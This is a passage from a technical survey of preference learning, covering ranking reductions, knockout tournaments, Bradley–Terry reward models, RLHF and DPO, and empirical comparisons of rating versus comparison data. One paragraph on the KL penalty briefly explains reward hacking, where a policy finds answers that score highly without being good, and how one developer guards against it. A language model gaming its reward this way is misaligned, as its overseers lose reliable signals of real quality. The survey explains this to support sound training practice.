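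All these results take r as given and do not indicate how hard it is to train a classifier with a small r. Regret is measured against the lowest loss that any conceivable classifier could achieve, so if the learner can fit only linear rules and the true preferences are not linear, r may stay large however much data there is. Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Reductions that Really Work*, acknowledge that splitting a task into simpler ones may create problems that a learner cannot solve well. In their example, one-versus-all training fails when one class lies between two others, but training a linear classifier for each pair avoids this failure.

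### Comparison with scores

A pair classifier that works by comparing two scores cannot produce cycles, so its preferences need no repair. Agarwal (2012), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, shows that sorting by those scores gives a ranking whose regret equals the classifier's regret, r. This matches QuickSort's bound without randomness. The result applies to RankSVM and the other methods that learn scores from pairs, though restricting the classifier to scores may increase r.

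Balcan and colleagues object to training scores on one item at a time, because when one grade is rare, the classification error can be small even if the ranking is poor. In the worst case, a regret of r per item becomes a ranking regret of nr, where n is the number of items.

Agarwal proves that training on single items with logistic, exponential or squared loss still limits the ranking regret, because these losses lead the learner to estimate each item's probability of being relevant. Suppose that items are independent draws from a population, that a share p of them is relevant, and that the estimates are wrong by δ on average. Two items can change places only if the gap between their true probabilities is no larger than the sum of their two errors. It follows that

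ranking regret ≤ δ / (p(1 − p))

The limit is 4δ if half the items are relevant but about 101δ if only one in 100 is, so the objection still holds when one grade is rare.

Scores are also cheaper at prediction time. The table counts calls to the learned function, taking QuickSort's averages for verdicts without cycles:

| Method | Calls for n items | Calls for 100 items | Limit on two-grade ranking regret |
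|---|---|---|---|
| Score each item, then sort | n | 100 | r, if measured on pairs |
| QuickSort, top 10 only | O(k log k + n) on average | about 250 | Not the whole order |
| QuickSort, whole list | O(n log n) on average | about 650 | r on average |
| Sorting by wins | n(n−1)/2 | 4,950 | 2r |

The number of calls matters more when each comparison requires a large language model. In *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?*, Wisznia, Bolaños and colleagues (2025) used such models to find the ten most relevant of 100 search results. Heapsort, another O(n log n) algorithm, needed the fewest comparisons, but its choice of each pair depends on the previous result. QuickSort's comparisons with a pivot are independent, so a model can process several at once. With two comparisons per batch, QuickSort needed 44% fewer model calls than heapsort. With 128 per batch, it was 5.52 times as fast and ranked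 the results about equally well.

Wisznia and colleagues describe intransitive verdicts from language models as an open problem. Ailon and Mohri's bounds allow for such verdicts but require random pivots, and Wisznia and colleagues' main experiments used the median of three items as the pivot.

### Tournaments for the single best option

A classifier that must choose one of k labels doesn't need to rank them all. *Error-Correcting Tournaments* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Ravikumar, 2009) measures its regret as the probability that the most likely label is correct minus the probability that the chosen label is correct. The paper's basic method, the filter tree, is a knockout tournament with a separate classifier for each match.

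Each classifier needs the right training examples. Suppose labels 1, 2 and 3 are correct with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A simple decision tree might first predict whether the correct label is in {1, 2}. The best prediction is yes, with probability 0.6, so the tree chooses label 1 or 2 and is right only 30% of the time. The filter tree first chooses between 1 and 2. If it chooses 1, the final classifier trains only on examples whose correct label is 1 or 3, so a good classifier picks 3.

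The regret of the filter tree is at most r times the number of rounds, or 3r for eight labels. Prediction can start from the final, whose classifier indicates which half of the draw contains the winner. The next classifier narrows this to a quarter, and so on, so eight labels need only three calls. A general predicate that takes the two options as inputs would have to be called for all seven matches.

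A single classifier error can eliminate the best label from a knockout tournament. Repeating the tournament independently doesn't improve the guarantee, because the same errors can occur in every repetition without raising the average regret. Beygelzimer and colleagues instead run m linked knockouts simultaneously, so a label is eliminated only after m losses. The m winners then play a final knockout in which later matches are longer. For instance, a label from a part of the draw with four first-phase winners must lose to its opponent four times to be eliminated.

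With m = 4 ln k, the tournament has O(log k) rounds and O(k log k) matches, and its regret is at most 5.5r. This guarantee is better than the plain knockout's only when there are more than 32 labels. A much larger m brings the factor of 5.5 down close to 3. If all matches count equally, no deterministic tournament can guarantee a factor below 2, and for large k, no deterministic tournament with a fixed number of rounds can guarantee a factor much below 3.

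The experiments covered only plain knockouts. On recordings of 26 spoken letters, a filter tree with logistic regression had an error rate of 26.5%. Training a classifier for each of the 325 pairs of letters and using them all reduced this to 8.4%. The filter tree probably did worse because its final match has to separate about half the letters from the other half with one linear rule, which is much harder than telling two letters apart. A knockout that used the pair classifiers also had an error rate of 8.4%, with 25 matches per recording instead of 325.

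## Scores as rewards for language models, 2017 to 2026

Since 2017, researchers have increasingly used learned preferences to train other models. In reinforcement learning, a model called the policy produces an output, such as a robot's movement or a written answer, and receives a number called the reward. Training then makes outputs with high rewards more probable. Designing a reward function by hand often requires a lot of knowledge about the task, as Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) note in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. The alternative is to learn the function from people's judgements.

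A utility function computes the reward for each output in one call, so 16 answers to a prompt take 16 calls, while comparing every pair takes 120. Comparing each answer with a single reference answer also takes 16 calls, but the rewards then depend on the reference. *Think Before You Score* (2026) gives this reason for using single-item scores to train image generators, and adds that a predicate whose verdict changes with the order of presentation could produce contradictory rewards for the same pair.

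Scores are also convenient for best-of-n sampling, in which a model generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This requires scoring each answer once. A knockout tournament takes n − 1 comparisons, but each involves reading two answers.

### Three routes from preferences to a policy

Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three ways to train a policy from comparisons.

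The first is to learn the policy directly. One early method keeps a probability distribution over possible policies, draws two of them, and asks an expert to compare the behaviour they produce. It then uses the answer to update the distribution. This can take many comparisons because each one provides little information about what to do in a particular situation.

The second approach is to learn a preference predicate, usually a classifier that predicts which of two actions is better in a given state. With a fixed set of actions, this is label ranking, where the state is the input and the actions are the labels. Comparing two actions is difficult because the benefits of a good action may appear only much later, so an expert must know the long-term consequences of both.

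The third approach is to learn a utility function and use it as the reward. People can then compare whole sequences of actions, which they find easier. If the utility of a sequence is the sum of the utilities of its steps, fitting the function to the comparisons also estimates how much each step contributed. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) suggests that this approach may need less data than the other two because it extracts more information from each observation.

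### Learning rewards from video clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the third route work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks than before. Their system runs three processes at the same time:

1. The policy acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to increase the predicted reward.
2. The system shows a person two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
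3. A neural network learns a reward for each step from all the comparisons so far.

The basic model is Bradley–Terry, where a clip's score is the sum of its predicted rewards. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. When one clip's score exceeds the other's by 1, this assumption lowers its predicted probability of winning from 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 ≈ 0.71. The probability always stays between 0.05 and 0.95, so one mistaken answer adds at most −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0 to the loss.

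"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) trained three reward networks on random resamples of the data and averaged their outputs. The system asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the networks disagreed most, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

With 700 comparisons, Christiano and colleagues' system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons, it did as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on some and clearly worse on others. It also trained a simulated robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. The team estimated that about 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

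Christiano and colleagues had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When they collected them only at the beginning, one policy for the game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so its rallies went on indefinitely. The reward network had learned only part of the goal from the early clips.

Christiano and colleagues also tested whether a utility function is learned better from ratings or from comparisons. For the ratings, they gave the network each clip's true total reward and trained it with squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied widely in size, which makes regression harder. On Atari, where the system used little more than the sign of each reward, neither kind of data was consistently better. They had chosen comparisons mainly because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them,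 but this test did not measure that advantage because its ratings were exact.

### The reward model for a language model

By 2022, researchers were using the same approach, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train language models to follow instructions. The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that turns its internal representation of the last token into a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. If people preferred answer y⁺ to answer y⁻, the loss is

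−ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

This is RankNet's loss applied to a much larger network. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for training reward models on comparisons. A later section discusses whether it has to be the default.

Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, and training compares only answers to the same prompt. A score of 3 for one prompt may therefore indicate a worse answer than a score of 1 for another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it produces, and warns against treating its raw score as an absolute utility.

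Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − λ × (the policy's divergence from the original model)

The second term is a penalty, and λ sets its strength. The penalty is needed because the reward model is an approximation, and a policy that moves too far can find answers that score highly without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how a chatbot developer guards against this. The developer trains both a single-answer scorer and a model that takes two answers as input, uses only the scorer for reinforcement learning, and evaluates the result with both.

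Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, making preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. DPO still uses a score, because the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training replaces the reward r in the Bradley–Terry loss.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Reward models can also learn from ratings, which can be less work to collect than comparisons and are sometimes the only data available. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), a language model needed 2,400 calls to rate a set of replies and 32,000 to compare them in pairs. But the ratings needed a carefully defined scale, and without a specific instruction they clustered between 5 and 7 out of 10. *WildReward* (2026) trains a scorer on users'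 reactions, graded from 1 to 4, to single answers in ordinary conversations, where there is no second answer to compare.

A fair comparison of ratings and pairwise choices requires both kinds of data for the same answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released such a dataset in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators saw a prompt with two answers, rated each answer for helpfulness and four other qualities on five-point scales, and then chose one of six options ranging from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They could also reject both answers, but they could not declare a tie.

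The two kinds of judgement mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one answer. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues had trained Bradley–Terry models on comparisons derived from ratings, with relatively poor results. They suspect that people judge answers differently when they know they are comparing them.

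Annotators often disagreed about the comparisons. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs with a wide spread or an average near zero, which left 6,766 pairs for training. The results therefore apply to fairly clear preferences.

They trained scorers from a language model with 70 billion parameters, using either squared error on the helpfulness ratings or one of three Bradley–Terry losses. If the preferred answer leads by a gap d and the strength of the preference is m, from 1 ("slightly better") to 3 ("much better"), the losses are:

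- regular: −ln σ(d)
- margin: −ln σ(d − m)
- scaled: −m ln σ(d)

For a gap of 1 and a strength of 3, these losses are 0.31, 2.13 and 0.94. The margin loss encourages a gap well above 3, while the scaled loss counts the comparison three times.

The test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each have a better and a worse answer. The score is the average accuracy across four categories.

| Loss | Trained from the language model | Trained from the regression model |
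|---|---|---|
| Squared error on helpfulness | 93.0 | |
| Bradley–Terry, regular | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley–Terry, margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Regression and the scaled loss did about equally well, given a standard error of roughly half a percentage point on each score. Wang and colleagues conclude that the type of data matters little if training uses all the information in it, including the strength of each preference. Training on ratings first and comparisons second gave 93.7. Moving the weights further in the direction they had changed from the first stage to the second raised this to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 models on the public leaderboard at the time. Wang and colleagues' models that read both answers at once scored at most 90.0.

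The two kinds of scorer suit different uses. Regression scores stay close to the rating scale of 0 to 4, so a developer can discard every answer below 3. The best Bradley–Terry scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and were comparable only within a prompt, so a single threshold for all prompts needs further calibration. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends Bradley–Terry scores for thresholds and filtering because they assess each image by itself, but this does not give all prompts a common zero point.

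The missing zero point does less harm in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues used REINFORCE, sampling four answers to each prompt and comparing each answer's reward with the average of the other three, so any amount added to all four rewards cancels. With their best scorer, this raised a language model's result on Arena Hard, a test of helpfulness, from 55.7 to 85.0, while the best version of DPO reached 52.9. The language model GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers, and the REINFORCE model's were about 27% longer on average than the original model's.

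### Learning how much better "better" is

The strengths 1, 2 and 3 in the margin and scaled losses are arbitrary. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the boundaries between the levels from the data instead. Their method uses thresholds as PRank does, but applies them to the gap between two scores. If the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, then a gap of 1 falls in the interval for "slightly better". Annotators are inconsistent, so the model assigns a probability to every level:

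P(level) = σ(upper threshold − gap) − σ(lower threshold − gap)

This gives "slightly better" a probability of 0.24 and "better" 0.26.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three smaller language models on two datasets and tested each on two benchmarks. The version with symmetric thresholds had the best average in seven of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. On Llama with the HelpSteer2 data, it scored 84.3 on RewardBench, against 80.2 for the margin loss and 75.7 for the scaled loss. On Mistral with the same data, the scaled loss scored higher, with 80.0 against 77.9 for symmetric thresholds.

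The method also made fewer and less confident mistakes than a regular Bradley–Terry model. On RewardBench, the number of errors fell from 433 to 282, and the average score gap in favour of the wrong answer fell from 3.8 to 0.5. The gap may have shrunk partly because the scores were on a smaller scale, since the training penalizes large thresholds and this also holds the scores down.

### Two heads on one network

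Wang and colleagues trained on ratings and comparisons one after the other. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train on both at once. A shared language model represents each answer as a list of numbers, and two linear output layers, or heads, read this representation. One head gives a single score and learns from comparisons. The other predicts ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The training minimises

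(average Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons) + (average squared error on the ratings)

The comparisons and ratings may cover different prompts and answers. The table gives RewardBench scores for each head when trained alone and when trained jointly. The smaller dataset combines 40,000 comparisons with human ratings, and the larger combines 400,000 comparisons with ratings by GPT models.

| Head | Base model | Smaller data: alone | Smaller data: joint | Larger data: alone | Larger data: joint |
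|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Gemma 2B | 64.2 | 71.0 | 68.2 | 72.8 |
| Ratings | Gemma 2B | 55.8 | 65.4 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Ratings | Mistral 7B | 66.0 | 79.9 | 76.3 | 80.7 |

Joint training helped in every case, but the joint models also had more data, since a head trained alone saw only one of the two datasets. A better control is a pair of separately trained models whose scores are averaged. Zhang and colleagues compared this pair with their joint model in best-of-n sampling with up to 405 answers per prompt, using a stronger reward model to judge the chosen answers. The separate pair did worse than a single Bradley–Terry model because its ratings model was weak. The answers chosen with the joint model kept improving as n grew.

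To explain why the two losses are compatible, Zhang and colleagues link squared error to pairwise error. Suppose the true preference probabilities follow a Bradley–Terry model, and the predicted scores of answers A and B are off by e_A and e_B. The gap between them is then off by e_A − e_B. The slope of σ is never more than 1/4, so the predicted probability of A over B is off by at most |e_A − e_B| / 4. Averaging over pairs gives

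average error in probability ≤ ¼ √(2 × mean squared error)

A mean squared error of 0.5 therefore limits the average error in probability to 0.25. The formula assumes that the errors of the two answers don't tend to have opposite signs. Without this assumption, the limit is ½ √(mean squared error), or about 0.35 in the example.

The bound holds in one direction, since shifting every score by the same amount can raise the squared error without changing the pairwise error. It also applies to squared error against the true Bradley–Terry scores, not people's ratings. If a one-point difference in ratings corresponds to log-odds of 3 in one part of the scale and 0.5 in another, a regression could predict the ratings perfectly and still give the wrong probabilities.

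Zhang and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, training the two heads jointly gives each a lower squared error than training it alone. Intuitively, each dataset adds information about the shared representation. The result requires a representation that can serve both kinds of judgement, which is plausible when highly rated answers also tend to win comparisons.

### A probability for every rating

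*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) produces ratings from a model trained on comparisons. The model, OPRM, reads one answer and assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9, using the probabilities that a language model already gives to those digits as its next token. To predict a comparison, it adds up the probabilities of all the cases in which the first answer gets the higher rating:

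P(A over B) = the sum over ratings s of P(A gets s) × P(B gets less than s)

Suppose answer A is rated 6, 7 or 8 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and answer B is rated 5, 6 or 7 with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Then A beats B with probability 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.76, B beats A with probability 0.04, and they tie with probability 0.20. Training maximises the probability that the preferred answer wins and doesn't use squared error. With continuous ratings, the Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the ratings follow Gumbel distributions of the same shape.

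This comparison of distributions can represent cycles, like the one among three items with noisy grades in the discussion of Herbrich and colleagues. But when OPRM serves as a reward model, it reduces each distribution to its average, so its final output is a utility function. All three averages in that example are 5, so the cycle becomes a three-way tie.

The OPRM experiments used 130,000 comparisons and language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2 over four benchmarks, against 71.3 for GPT-4o, the best earlier model in the test. In a cleaner comparison, which kept the same network, replacing OPRM's loss with the Bradley–Terry loss reduced accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1% on each benchmark. In a separate test on role-playing, OPRM scored 64.3 and a Bradley–Terry model with a margin scored 64.2.

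Training on comparisons alone pushes every winner's score towards 9 and every loser's towards 1, even if both answers are good. A second training method therefore labels some answers "bad", "normal" or "good" and shifts the model's probability for them towards scores of 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 respectively. On RewardBench, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. The effect on ranking was mixed. For the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 66.1 to 67.3 on a benchmark of verifiable answers but fell from 91.3 to 88.9 on RewardBench. The paper suggests that errors in the partly automated labels caused the inconsistency.

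### Fitting ratings or their differences

If ratings are already available, a learner can fit them directly or fit the differences between the ratings of answers to the same prompt. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods. It assumes that the expected rating is f(x, y) + b(x), where b(x) depends only on the prompt. For example, some prompts are harder, so all their answers get low ratings.

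This can mislead a regression on the ratings themselves. Suppose a scorer uses only the number of worked examples in an answer. For an easy prompt, answers with 0 and 1 examples get ratings of 4 and 5. For a hard prompt, answers with 2 and 3 examples get ratings of 1 and 2. Within each prompt, one more example raises the rating by 1. But a straight line fitted to all four points has a slope of −1, so the regression puts both pairs in the wrong order. Fitting the rating differences within each prompt gives the correct slope of +1, because b(x) cancels. This is equivalent to the regression of Cossock and Zhang with a free constant for each query.

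Lee and colleagues prove limits on the error of each method. Let there be N_x prompts with N_a rated answers each, N = N_x × N_a ratings in all, and M candidate scoring functions. Leaving out constant factors, the squared error, after subtracting each prompt's average, is at most

ratings: ε + [(F² + FR)/N_x + v/N] × ln(M/δ)

differences: [F²/N_x + (v + FR)/N] × ln(M/δ)

where F is the largest score any candidate gives, R is the largest rating, v is the variance of the noise, and each limit fails with probability at most δ. The term ε is the smallest squared error that any candidate can achieve on the expected ratings. It does not shrink with more data, and differences avoid it. They also divide the term FR by all N ratings instead of only by the number of prompts.

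For linear scores, neither direct regression nor fitting differences is always better. Taking differences discards what could be learned by comparing ratings across prompts, which loses a lot of information when most answers to the same prompt are alike. In a simulation with 200 prompts and eight answers each, direct regression did better when b(x) was zero, and differences did better when one kind of answer was rare and b(x) varied more.

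Lee and colleagues then trained linear scorers on a language model's representations of its own answers to 800 prompts, using ratings from three existing reward models. The scorers chose among answers to 200 new prompts. With 64 or more rated answers per training prompt, fitting differences led to significantly better choices under all three reward models. With 512, it reduced the gap in rating between the chosen answer and the best available one by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% under the three models. People rarely rate 64 answers to one prompt, so this advantage matters mainly when the ratings come from a model or an automatic checker.

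## Whether reward scores need the Bradley–Terry model, 2024 to 2026

The Bradley–Terry loss trains a reward model to predict how often people prefer one answer to another. Sun and colleagues argue that this is more than many applications need. Best-of-n sampling, for example, keeps the answer with the highest score, so any scorer that ranks the answers correctly will select the best one. If the true scores are 2, 1 and 0, a scorer that returns 0.3, 0.2 and −5 selects the same answer, although it implies the wrong preference probability for every pair.

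Sun and colleagues call a learned score order-consistent if it ranks any two answers in the same order as the true score. The learned score is then an increasing function of the true one.

The learner cannot observe the true order and has to work from judgements that contain errors. Sun and colleagues assume that the judge picks the better answer with a probability that lies between 1/2 and 1 and rises with the gap between the true scores. The Bradley–Terry model and Thurstone's model both satisfy this assumption. Since the better answer in every pair wins more often than it loses, the true order agrees, on average, with at least as many judgements as any other order. A learner can therefore aim simply to agree with as many judgements as possible.

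Requiring correct probabilities is a stronger condition, especially for one-sided pairs. Raising a predicted probability from 0.50 to 0.51 widens the Bradley–Terry score gap by 0.04, but raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 widens it by 0.70. Small errors in extreme probabilities therefore become large errors in the scores.

Measuring the benefit of best-of-n selection doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model either. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) points out that the rate at which best-of-n answers beat ordinary ones depends only on the pairwise preference probabilities, whether or not those probabilities come from scores.

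### Labelling answers as won or lost

Sun and colleagues propose a simpler way to learn a score. They split each comparison into two training examples, labeling the preferred answer "won" and the other "lost". An ordinary classifier then learns to predict the label from one answer alone. The score is the classifier's logit, the log-odds it assigns to "won".

The classifier is still a utility function, because it takes one answer and returns one number. RankSVM also learns a score by classification, but it classifies the difference between two items, while this method splits each pair into separate answers before training.

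The classifier estimates how often an answer beats a typical opponent. Take the three items from the worked example of the Bradley–Terry model, with odds of 3 for A over B and 2 for B over C, and suppose that each meets the other two equally often:

| Answer | Bradley–Terry score | Chance of winning | Classifier's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.79 | 0.80 | 1.41 |
| B | 0.69 | 0.46 | −0.17 |
| C | 0 | 0.24 | −1.16 |

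The order is the same, but the gap between A and B is 1.58 instead of 1.10. The logits no longer give the right probabilities for individual pairs.

The method relies on answers facing similar opponents. Suppose A met only answers as good as itself and won half the time, while B met only a weaker answer, C, and won two thirds of the time. The classifier would then put B above A, even if A were better. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for the strength of the opponents, provided that chains of comparisons connect the answers. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, both answers to a prompt were normally random samples from the same language model, so neither had systematically stronger opponents.

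### The 12,000 runs

Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs. The answers came from the language models Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra training on demonstrations. The prompts came from two main datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing reward model supplied the "true" score of each answer, and a simulated annotator chose between two answers, making more errors when their scores were close.

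The Bradley–Terry scorer was a small neural network. The classifier was either the same kind of network or a set of boosted decision trees. All of them took a fixed numerical representation of the answer as input. The experimenters then used each trained scorer to pick the best of 500 answers to each test prompt and recorded how much this raised the true score.

With 40,000 comparisons, Sun and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Above that level the classifiers did better, and their performance fell less as errors increased. The classifiers also did better at every training size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons when the annotator's reliability stayed at its default setting. They used the same settings throughout and did not tune the methods separately, so tuning could change the size of these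 differences.

The annotator followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, choosing the better answer with probability σ(βd), where d is the gap between the true scores and β sets the annotator's reliability. The classifiers therefore won because they learned more from limited, noisy data, not because the model was wrong. The experiments also could not test cyclic preferences, since every judgement came from true scores.

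Sun and colleagues present being able to use decision trees as an advantage of classification. But trees do not require splitting up the comparisons, since the winners of the Yahoo contest had already trained boosted trees on pairs.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Neither method requires both answers to be to the same prompt, and Sun and colleagues found that mixing prompts helped. Two answers from one model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so choosing between them is close to guessing. If the true scores for each prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and β is 1, the annotator labels about 67% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If differences between prompts raise the overall standard deviation to 2, the annotator labels about 78% of random pairs across prompts correctly.

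To test this explanation, the experimenters scored ten answers to each prompt. When they trained on pairs of the two middle answers, same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful scorer, while cross-prompt comparisons worked much better. Cross-prompt comparisons made little difference when the pairs were the best and worst answers. The score gaps in randomly chosen pairs were about as small as those in the middle pairs, which suggests that cross-prompt comparisons would help with ordinary preference data.

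Cross-prompt comparisons would also give Bradley–Terry scores a common zero point. But while a reward model's scores for a poem and an explanation of tax law are easy to compare, a person may have no clear basis for preferring one text to the other. The simulation therefore probably overstates how well the method would work with human annotators.

### When training needs the gaps

The right order is not always enough for reinforcement learning. With the usual penalty for diverging from the original model, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

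(its original probability) × e^(r/λ)

where r is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose three answers start out equally likely and λ is 1. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 lead to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Rewards of 2, 0.2 and 0 have the same order but lead to 0.77, 0.13 and 0.10.

Kallus (2025) shows in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt does not change the policy. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change it either, if λ is adjusted to keep the policy's divergence the same. Any other distortion of the rewards can change the policy. Order consistency is therefore too weak for this kind of training, but the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model is still not essential.

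Comparisons can reveal the curve because score gaps must add up. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time. If a single increasing curve converts score gaps into probabilities, the gap that produces 80% must be twice the gap that produces 70%. Under the logistic curve, A would beat C 84% of the time, so that curve is wrong for these data. Kallus proves that varied enough comparisons among three or more answers determine the rewards up to the harmless changes, and gives three methods for learning a policy without fixing the curve in advance. One of them fits the best never-decreasing curve for each candidate policy. The tests, on synthetic data and the language model Qwen3, are proofs of concept.

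*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) applies a similar idea to sports. The method alternates between adjusting the players' scores and fitting the curve by isotonic regression. In experiments with football, baseball and tennis results, it could improve both the predicted probabilities and the rankings. Both approaches still assume that a score exists.

### What comparisons reveal about a utility function

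*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, by Luise Ge, Brendan Juba and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, studies two different goals, predicting a person's choices and knowing what the person values. The utilities it considers are linear, with non-negative feature weights that sum to 1.

They begin with passive learning, in which the learner receives comparisons but cannot choose them. If the answers contain no errors, predicting new choices is easy. To keep the share of wrong predictions below ε with probability 1 − δ, the learner needs a number of comparisons proportional to at most

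(m + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where m is the number of features. This is the standard result for learning a linear classifier.

Noise makes prediction harder when the items in a pair are nearly tied, because each answer is close to a coin flip. Ge and colleagues prove that no method can be efficient for every distribution of pairs under the Bradley–Terry model or Thurstone's model. Efficient learning is possible under both models if the pairs are spread out enough that near-ties are rare.

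Recovering the weights can be impossible even without noise. Suppose a person judges flats by size and quietness, with weights w and 1 − w, and one flat in every pair is both larger and quieter. The person always chooses that flat, whatever w is, so a learner can predict every choice without learning anything about w.

Noise can help here because the rate of inconsistent choices indicates the size of the utility gap, as in Thurstone's method. Suppose the better flat leads by two units of size and one of quietness, so the utility gap is 2w + (1 − w) = 1 + w. If the person's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model and they choose this flat 82% of the time, the log-odds are about 1.5, so w is about 0.5. A different assumed error curve would give a different weight. With more features, the pairs must also differ in enough directions to separate the weights.

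A learner that chooses its own questions can recover the weights without such help. It can ask whether the person would give up one unit of quietness for one of size. A yes means w is above 0.5. It can then ask whether the person would give up three units of quietness for one of size, which tests whether w is above 0.75. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers narrow it to about 0.001. For m features, the method of Ge and colleagues needs a number of questions proportional to m ln(√m/ε) to bring the weights within ε of the true ones.

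If the answers contain errors, the learner repeats each question and takes the majority answer. An almost even split is also useful, because it means that the true weights lie close to the boundary being tested. With two features, logistic errors and a target of 0.01, the person gives the better answer only about 50.25% of the time at the required precision, and the bound is on the order of 160,000 repetitions. The method also requires options with exactly the right features, which are much harder to construct for written answers than for imaginary flats.

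### What a fitted score means when the model is wrong

These results assume that people's choices come from a score. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead. A dataset consists of triplets (x, y⁺, y⁻), in which y⁺ is the preferred answer to prompt x and y⁻ is the rejected one. If P is the distribution of these triplets, then the preference it contains for answer y over answer z is

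ω(y over z | x) = P(x, y, z) / (P(x, y, z) + P(x, z, y))

The quantity ω is the share of comparisons between the two answers that y wins. Pukdee and colleagues call it the conditional preference distribution. It exists for any comparison data, including data with cycles.

Their main theorem connects ω to the way the data arose. Suppose that, for each prompt, the preferred answer comes from a distribution p₊ and the rejected answer comes independently from a distribution p₋. Then the Bradley–Terry model fits ω exactly, with the score

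r(x, y) = ln(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x))

The proof follows from the odds of y over z, which are p₊(y)p₋(z) / (p₊(z)p₋(y)), or the ratio p₊(y)/p₋(y) divided by the same ratio for z. For example, if A makes up 60% of preferred answers and 10% of rejected ones, its ratio is 6. If B makes up 30% and 20%, its ratio is 1.5. The odds of A over B are therefore 4, so A wins 80% of their comparisons.

The classifier of Sun and colleagues uses equal numbers of preferred and rejected answers, so the same ratio gives the odds that an answer is labeled "won". When preferred and rejected answers are independent, the classifier and the Bradley–Terry model therefore have the same target scores, including the gaps between them.

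A developer can ensure independence by taking preferred answers from one generator and rejected answers from another. Producing the preferred answer by editing the rejected one makes the two dependent, which Pukdee and colleagues treat as a warning that the model may not fit. This dependence does not prove that the model fails, because the converse part of the theorem shows only that if the model fits, some independent distribution has the same preferences. The actual data may still be dependent.

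When the model does not fit, training finds a compromise. Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss is equivalent to minimising the average, over the compared pairs, of

ω ln(ω/q) + (1 − ω) ln((1 − ω)/(1 − q))

where q is the probability that the scores predict. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals ω. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so changing which pairs people compare can change the fitted scores even if nobody's preferences change.

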